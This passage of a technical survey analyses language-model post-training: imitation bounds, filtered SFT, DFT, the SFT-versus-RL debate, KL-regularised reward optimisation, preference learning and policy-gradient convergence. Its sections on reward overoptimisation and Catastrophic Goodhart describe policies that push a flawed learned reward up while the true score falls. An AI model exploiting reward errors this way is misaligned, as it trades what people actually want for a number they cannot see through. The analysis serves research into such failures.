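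With a million policies in the class, 10,000 demonstrations, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether responses have ten tokens or 10,000. Length can still affect the bound through $|\Pi|$. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its class need not grow with length, but if each position had its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$. Real classes are much larger than a million policies. Rank-1 LoRA with 3 million weights at 16 bits each has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 33 million, and the bound drops below 1 only after about 270 million demonstrations. The theorem explains why long responses need not be harder to imitate, but it doesn't predict how well a real model will do.

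Most demonstrators do not always give the same response. For those who vary, the leading term of the bound becomes proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is at most the variance of the demonstrator's score. In the three-answer example, this variance is 0.15 for a demonstrator with probabilities (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) and zero for one who always answers $c$. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, while twice as many are enough for the consistent demonstrator.

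Foster, Block and Misra prove that online imitation learning, in which the expert corrects the model's own attempts, cannot improve on the log-loss guarantee in the worst case without further assumptions about the policy class. Such corrections would be expected to help if the model's own mistakes were the main difficulty. The authors caution that the result may not account for practical problems such as a class that does not contain the expert's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified tests with text-generating transformers gave mostly similar results, though less clear ones.

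### Close to the demonstrator, but not above

The realisability assumption fails when the demonstrator has information the model lacks. If a writer looks up dates before writing them down, a model that is given only the prompt cannot match the writer. The policy with the lowest loss then guesses dates with realistic frequencies, which is a poor way to answer questions.

The prompts must also come from the same distribution in training and in use. If 10% of users' prompts are of a kind missing from the demonstrations, the theorem covers only the other 90%, and the model could score zero on the missing kind. The theorem also requires training to reach the exact minimum of the loss.

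When the premises hold, the model performs about as well as the demonstrator, and accurate imitation also prevents it from doing much better. If the two disagree on at most 2% of responses and scores lie between 0 and 1, the model's expected score is within 0.02 of the demonstrator's. To get a model that is better than the demonstrator, developers have to change which responses it imitates.

### Training on selected responses

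A common way to do this is rejection sampling, in which developers sample many responses, keep those that pass a test and run SFT on them. In the three-answer example, suppose they sample from the base model and keep answers that score at least 0.5. This leaves $b$ and $c$ in their original ratio of 29 to 1. SFT copies this distribution, so the new policy is (0, 0.967, 0.033) and the expected score rises from 0.155 to 0.517.

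Nearly all of the gain comes from dropping $a$. The probability of $c$ rises only from 1% to 3.3%, because filtering divides the probabilities of $b$ and $c$ by the same pass rate, 0.30. Repeating the procedure with the same filter changes nothing, since every answer now passes. A filter that keeps only $c$ would produce a perfect policy, but it would discard 99% of the samples and might leave nothing to train on.

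Filtered SFT also has a connection to reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as maximising a lower bound on expected reward. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 otherwise, so that the expected reward is the pass rate. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out step by step, rewrites the pass rate as an average over the base model's samples and applies the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$ to the ratio of the two policies:

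$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}A(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[A(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, only $\log\pi(y)$ depends on the trained policy, and $A$ removes every rejected sample. Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the kept responses, so lowering the SFT loss raises a lower bound on the pass rate.

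The inequality is exact only when $u=1$, so the bound equals the pass rate when the policy is the base model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the base model. The table shows this for the three-answer example.

| Policy for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Pass rate | Lower bound | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 (base model) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
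| 0, 0.967, 0.033 (after filtered SFT) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.517 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.033, 0.967 | 1 | −0.28 | 0.983 |

The last three policies all pass every time, but the bound is highest for the one that keeps the base model's ratio of $b$ to $c$. The bound is negative for the best policy in the table.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance-weighted SFT, which multiplies each sample's term by the ratio of the current policy to the base policy. This amounts to applying the inequality around the current policy instead of the base model. Their method also accepts graded scores instead of pass or fail. Weighting the toy samples by their scores, without importance weights, raises $c$ to 6.5%. If developers then repeat the fit with importance weights, solving it exactly each time, the odds of $c$ against $b$ double each round, and $c$ reaches 52% after five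 rounds. By then the weight on each sample of $c$ is about 52, so the outcome depends on a few rare samples. In practice, the method restricts the weights to a fixed range, which *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives as 0.2 to 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and describe their methods as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms.

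### The inverse-probability weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare the gradients of the two methods instead of their objectives. In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses. The SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ can take the same form:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

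On this reading, SFT gives a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and then divides by the response's probability. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation. Wu and colleagues argue that the division makes gradients excessively large when a demonstration is improbable under the model, which destabilises training and encourages overfitting. They propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability $p_t$:

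$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the optimiser to treat $p_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The derivation is correct, but the weight does not by itself make the gradient large. If the demonstration is $c$ and the model gives it probability 0.01, sampling produces $c$ on average once in 100 draws, and the weight of 100 exactly offsets that rarity. In this example, the SFT gradient with respect to the three logits is at most $\sqrt2$ long for any demonstration. DFT makes the gradient for $c$ 100 times smaller. One step with a learning rate of 1 then raises the probability of $c$ from 1% to 1.02%, compared with 4.5% under SFT.

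DFT multiplies the gradient of $\log p$ by $p$, which gives the gradient of $p$, so it maximises the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens rather than their logarithms. For answers of one token, the optimum puts all probability on the demonstrator's most common answer. With a demonstrator whose probabilities are (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), the optimal model always answers $c$ and scores 1, while exact imitation scores 0.65. With demonstrations from the toy base model, it always answers $a$ and scores 0. DFT loses the guarantee of staying close to the demonstrator, and in this setting it scores higher than exact imitation only if the most common answer scores higher than the demonstrator's average.

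Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On the OlympiadBench benchmark, SFT reduced this model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT raised average accuracy by 15 to 16 points for each of the three models built for mathematics, but by only 3.5 and 10 points for the two general-purpose Llama models. This fits the calculation above, because DFT learns little from tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The tests sampled answers at temperature 1, meaning directly from the model's distribution. This favors a model that concentrates probability on its most likely answers, so part of the gain may not reflect better reasoning.

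### New rules at test time

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against SFT. The paper uses Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learns to give compass directions and must then use relative ones, such as "left". Other tests change the card colours or use a different city. The prompt always states the rule. After some initial SFT, the model receives either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation.

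| Test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

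The rows for relative directions give the accuracy of single steps.

Imitation theory does not rule out the failures of SFT. If the rule in the prompt is always that jacks count as 10, a policy that depends on the rule and one that ignores it can have the same loss on every demonstration. But reinforcement learning also used a single rule in training, and its rewards did not distinguish these two policies either. Its advantage over SFT must come from something else, perhaps from changing the model less.

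The two methods also used different information. During reinforcement learning, the model got feedback on its errors from a checker and could try again. Accuracy on the new card values improved by 0.48 points with one check per problem and by 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning failed without initial SFT and could not repair a model that had already had too much SFT.

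In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and traced it to the fixed prompt. In one test they announced a new card rule but scored answers by the old one. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT succeeded 68% of the time, close to its 71% under the training rule, so it was mostly ignoring the announcement. They then varied the rules in the training prompts and also tried demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for the same model on the card game.

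| Training | Training rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varied rules were enough for new values of familiar size, but larger values required reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with both varied rules and reasoning outperformed reinforcement learning on everything except five-card hands.

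These results show that SFT can generalise to new rules, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning. The reasoning demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, keeping only its correct responses. Imitation theory predicts that a student will come close to such a demonstrator. The reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes weak. On Sokoban, the Llama model solved only 43% of the training type of puzzle after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning with varied prompts. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each method by its average test result, and they acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and two models.

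Two 2026 papers continued the dispute. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* treats the gap as real for models that read images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close it. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct solution per problem, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. SFT came close when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of attempts, made its performance comparable to that of reinforcement learning.

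The best SFT dataset was of this larger size, with 90% of the solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Training on it led to a higher average than reinforcement learning did. As in the previous study, SFT depended on data that reinforcement learning had produced. The lower-bound argument also does not cover the benefit of incorrect solutions, because it gives rejected responses no weight. Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contain useful correct steps.

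The averages may partly measure the format of answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%. It scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% probably means that most of the answers could not be extracted for scoring.

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem for a one-layer transformer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods of solving it, and most demonstrations use the same method. Each test prompt allows only one method. After a single large gradient step, reinforcement learning has an error of order $K^{-3}$ on every method. SFT does as well on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but its accuracy is at most 50% on those that make up $1/K$ or less. With $K=100$, these thresholds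 are 22% and 1%, so at most four methods can reach the 22% threshold. Reinforcement learning does well partly because the analysis uses the exact gradient of the expected reward, so it never has to find a rare method by sampling.

Hou and colleagues use this theorem to explain why SFT improves with more data. In their experiments, larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and the trained models used those methods more often. However, the theorem's condition is about a method's share of the data. Drawing more solutions from the same source increases how many times a rare method appears but doesn't change its expected share.

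## The best policy for a learned reward

Imitation keeps a model close to its demonstrator, so developers who want a better model usually train it to earn a high reward. Because the reward may be wrong, most methods also penalise the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

The best policy is the reweighted base model that appeared in the discussion of coverage:

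$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this equation to do without a separate reward model.) Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$$

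The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.25$, the factors for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and $Z$ is 3.39. The best policy is (0.207, 0.632, 0.161), and the expected score rises from 0.155 to 0.477. Answer $c$ becomes 16 times as likely but still comes last, because it started at 1%.

$\pi_\beta$ has the highest expected reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the base model is no larger than its own. A policy with a higher expected reward and no larger a divergence would score higher on the penalised objective, which $\pi_\beta$ maximises. Varying $\beta$ therefore gives the highest expected reward available at each KL divergence.

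### How much reward a KL divergence allows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gain in expected reward is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi_\beta)\big)$$

The proof is to average the equation for $r$ under each policy and subtract one average from the other, which cancels $\beta\log Z$. In the example, the two divergences are 0.689 and 0.600. They sum to 1.289, and a quarter of that is 0.322, which is the gain from 0.155 to 0.477.

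Earlier work gave only an upper bound on the gain in reward, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this bound for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with divergence $K$ from the base model gains at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same argument covers scores between 0 and 1 with $\sigma = 1/2$. With this value of $\sigma$, the bound for the three-answer example is 0.587, well above the true gain of 0.322.

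The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is compatible with the square-root scaling, although they write that it disproves that scaling. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed, the reweighting raises their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and each KL divergence is $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain then equals both $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the square-root scaling, and $\beta$ times the sum of the divergences, as in the theorem. The new theorem's advantage is that it is exact for any distribution of rewards.

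It also leads to a way of estimating the limit before any training. Sample $n$ responses from the base model, score them, and compute

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

The first term estimates the expected reward of $\pi_\beta$ by reweighting the samples, and the second is the base model's average reward. The same samples give an estimate of the KL divergence. The method works badly when a few rare responses matter most. In the example, 100 samples may well not include $c$. The typical estimate is then 0.23 instead of 0.32 at $\beta = 0.25$, and 0.35 instead of 0.76 at $\beta = 0.1$.

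Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the estimated limit with three methods on two tasks. Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had to respond safely to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses. A Pythia model with one billion weights had to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The methods were best-of-N with up to 10,000 responses per prompt and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The table gives the largest gain in reward for each method, over 13 training configurations per algorithm on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR.

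| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N reached at least 98% of the limit on both tasks, while the reinforcement learning algorithms reached between 55% and 77%. One possible reason for their shortfall is that gradient steps make slow use of rare good responses. (The PPO figure for TL;DR comes from a run so noisy that it was left out of the main comparison.)

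The close match at the top of the range is partly due to how Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit, using 10,000 samples per prompt. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\hat\Delta$ becomes the reward of the best of those samples minus their average, which is also what best-of-10,000 achieves. The result is more informative at smaller KL divergences, where 10,000 samples are plenty, and best-of-N stayed on or near the limit there too. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 also comes close, with an expected score of 0.400 compared with the highest possible score of 0.413 at the same KL divergence. However, best-of-N must generate $N$ responses every time someone uses the model, whereas a trained policy generates one.

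### Learning the reward from comparisons

These results take the reward as given, but developers usually have to estimate it from people's choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this step for a reward that is linear in $d$ fixed features, $r(x,y) = \langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ from $n$ comparisons satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

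$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\langle \hat\theta-\theta^*,\; \phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big\rangle^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference between two compared responses. The number $\gamma$ shrinks quickly if rewards can be large. Allowing rewards of up to 5 in size instead of 1 multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 870. When one response is much better, labellers nearly always choose it, and their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

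This guarantee is an average over the compared pairs, but a policy that maximises the estimated reward chooses the response with the highest estimate, even if that response was rarely compared. Suppose that $c$ has a true score of 0 and appears in only one comparison, against $b$. The labeller wrongly prefers $c$ with probability 0.38, in which case the fit gives $c$ the highest score the model class allows and the policy always answers $c$. It then loses 0.5 compared with answering $b$, so the expected loss is 0.19, even after a million further comparisons between $a$ and $b$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an example with four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

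Their remedy, called pessimism, is to consider every reward function that is consistent with the data, up to the error bound above, and choose the policy whose lowest expected reward over these functions is highest. A policy that answers $c$ then scores badly, because a single comparison is consistent with a very low reward for $c$. In general, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most the bound above multiplied by a coverage factor, which measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. The comparisons need not cover the bad responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

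Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, and nobody can compute the set of consistent reward functions exactly for them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the base model serves a similar purpose. The penalty is an imperfect substitute because it treats two responses alike if the base model gives them equal probability, even if labellers have compared one a thousand times and the other never.

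Coverage can fail even when every response appears in many comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of labellers who compare step-by-step answers only with each other and direct answers only with each other. Adding 10 to the reward of every step-by-step answer does not change the predicted choices in any of these comparisons, so the data cannot determine which group is better.

### Annotators who disagree

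The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, but people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a labeller prefers the response to another one. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

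Suppose 60% of labellers rank the three answers $c, b, a$ and 40% rank them $b, a, c$. Then 60% prefer $c to each alternative, so the Borda count of $c$ is 0.6. Everyone prefers $b$ to $a$ and 40% prefer $b$ to $c$, so the Borda count of $b$ is 0.7. The fitted reward of $b$ is about 0.3 higher than that of $c$, which wrongly implies that 58% of labellers prefer $b$ to $c$. If labellers had compared only $b$ and $c$, the fit would have put $c$ first.

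A fitted reward also need not rank responses by their average utility to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.12, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant. The fitted reward does rank responses by average utility if hidden context, such as a user's income, acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Without a condition like this, no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

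One reply is to drop the single score and treat alignment as a game between policies. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a labeller prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from a rival policy $\pi'$. With finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. When 60% of labellers rank the answers $c, b, a$, that policy always answers $c$, and adding or removing $a$ makes no difference. It also exists when preferences form a cycle. But it still leaves out the Pell Grant, because it depends on how many people prefer a response and ignores how strongly they do.

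Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a wide distribution indicating disagreement. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred a harmful response to a safe one 25.1% of the time on jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around safety training). A model that ranked responses by a low quantile of their predicted distributions preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without the low quantile, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from avoiding disputed responses. They did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

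### When a higher reward means a worse policy

The table shows the best penalised policy as the penalty weakens in the earlier case, where $c$ has a true score of 0 but the reward model gives it 1. The other two rewards are correct.

| $\beta$ | Probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ | KL divergence from base | Expected reward | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.145 |
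| 0.5 | 0.448, 0.505, 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.252 |
| 0.25 | 0.207, 0.632, 0.161 | 0.69 | 0.477 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.003, 0.163, 0.834 | 3.58 | 0.916 | 0.082 |

At first the policy mostly replaces $a$ with $b$, which raises the true score. Further optimisation replaces $b$ with $c$, and overoptimisation occurs: the true score falls below that of the base model while the reward keeps rising. The true score peaks near $\beta = 0.235$, but a developer who sees only the reward cannot tell where the peak is.

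Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the truth and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a policy against each. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed the curves

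$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(p - q\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(p - q\log d)$$

with different constants $p$ and $q$ for each method. They fitted the first curve using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model.

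Selecting for an imperfect reward does not always lower the true score. Gao and colleagues consider a true score with a normal distribution and a reward equal to that score plus independent normal noise. Selecting for high reward then partly selects for noise, but if the score and the noise have equal variance, the true score still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of reward. So the decline they measured must have another cause, such as errors that are largest on particular kinds of responses, as with $c$ in the table.

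Large, rare errors are especially dangerous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential. They prove that with such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high expected reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with practically no gain in true utility, so a KL penalty does not rule these policies out. For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the base model. A policy can make rewards above one million occur once in 100,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. This adds at least 10 to the expected reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015.

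If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Independence is essential, since the error in the three-answer example is bounded and still causes a collapse. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on true utility.

They also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found some, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured rewards, which give only indirect evidence about the errors.

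Developers often average several reward models to reduce errors, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a justification for this. Suppose $n$ reward models are independent draws from the same training process, their rewards are bounded, and their expected value equals the true reward. Then the gap in expected true score between the policy trained on their mean and the policy trained on the true reward shrinks at a rate of order $1/\sqrt n$.

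The constant in this bound can be enormous. The underlying bound on the harm from a reward error allows a loss of 22.7 in the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, while the actual loss is 0.41. The assumption that errors average out is also strong. If labellers share a bias, such as a liking for a confident tone, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to learn it, and averaging will not remove it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

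Developers who want to avoid overoptimisation need to know how far their data allows them to move from the base model. Aouad and colleagues address this with a simplified model, in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward and a given prompt admits each response with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the base model can gain more than

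$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Some choice of comparisons achieves this up to a constant factor. It makes sense to let $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps little. With $p = 0.001$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data limit on $K$ from 6.4 to 8.7 and the maximum gain by 17%.

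Assuming that rewards are independent is pessimistic, because a comparison then gives no information about responses that labellers have not seen, whereas a real reward model generalises from similar responses. Even so, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion weights provided the true scores in these experiments.

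## Whether reinforcement learning reaches that policy

The formula for $\pi_\beta$ describes the best policy but gives no practical way to produce it, since computing the constant $Z$ requires summing over every possible response. Reinforcement learning instead starts from the base model and follows the gradient of the expected reward. In the experiments above, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the estimated reward limit, and policy gradient theory suggests some reasons.

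### How hard the gradient pushes each answer

Suppose each answer $y$ has its own logit $\theta_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Raising $\theta_y$ increases $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other $\pi(y')$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

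$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

The bracket is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average. In the three-answer example, the average is 0.155, and the gradients for the logits of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −0.1085, +0.1001 and +0.0085. Answer $c$ has the largest advantage but only 1% of the probability, so its gradient is about one twelfth of $b$'s. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of $c$ from 1% to 1.05%, whereas one SFT step on $c$ raised it to 4.5%.

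Even with exact gradients and a correct reward, further steps make $c$ less likely for a while. By step 35, $b$ has 95% of the probability and the expected score is 0.48, but $c$ has fallen to 0.6%. The probability of $c$ bottoms out at 0.39% around step 160 and passes 50% only after about 600 steps.

### Convergence with exact gradients

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that training does get there in the end. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate logit for each answer, and exact gradients. With a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most

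$$J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{5}{p_{\min}^2\, t}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any time during training. They also show that it never falls to zero. In the three-answer example $p_{\min}$ is 0.0039, so the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after more than 3 million steps. The real number is about 1,500.

How quickly the algorithm reaches the best policy depends heavily on where it starts. Mei and colleagues ran it on three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

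A KL penalty improves the rate. Mei and colleagues prove that with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step instead of in proportion to $1/t$. The KL penalty is an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ with $\beta\log\pi_0(y)$ added to each reward, so the same proof applies. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ removes at least a fraction $\eta\beta\min_y\pi(y)$ of the remaining error in the logits. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\eta = 1$, this fraction is 0.25% at the base model and about 4% near the optimum. But the fraction depends on the probability of the least likely response. A real language model has $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so some response must have a probability of at most $10^{-510}$, which makes the guaranteed rate practically zero.

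Long tasks can be much worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a decision problem in which the agent moves through a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which determines how far ahead rewards matter. Even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, getting the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

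$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Each state in the chain has to wait for earlier ones, and its waiting time is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the next in this sequence takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

This result does not apply when the whole response is one action, because the rate from Mei and colleagues holds in that case. It is more relevant to models that act over many turns. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

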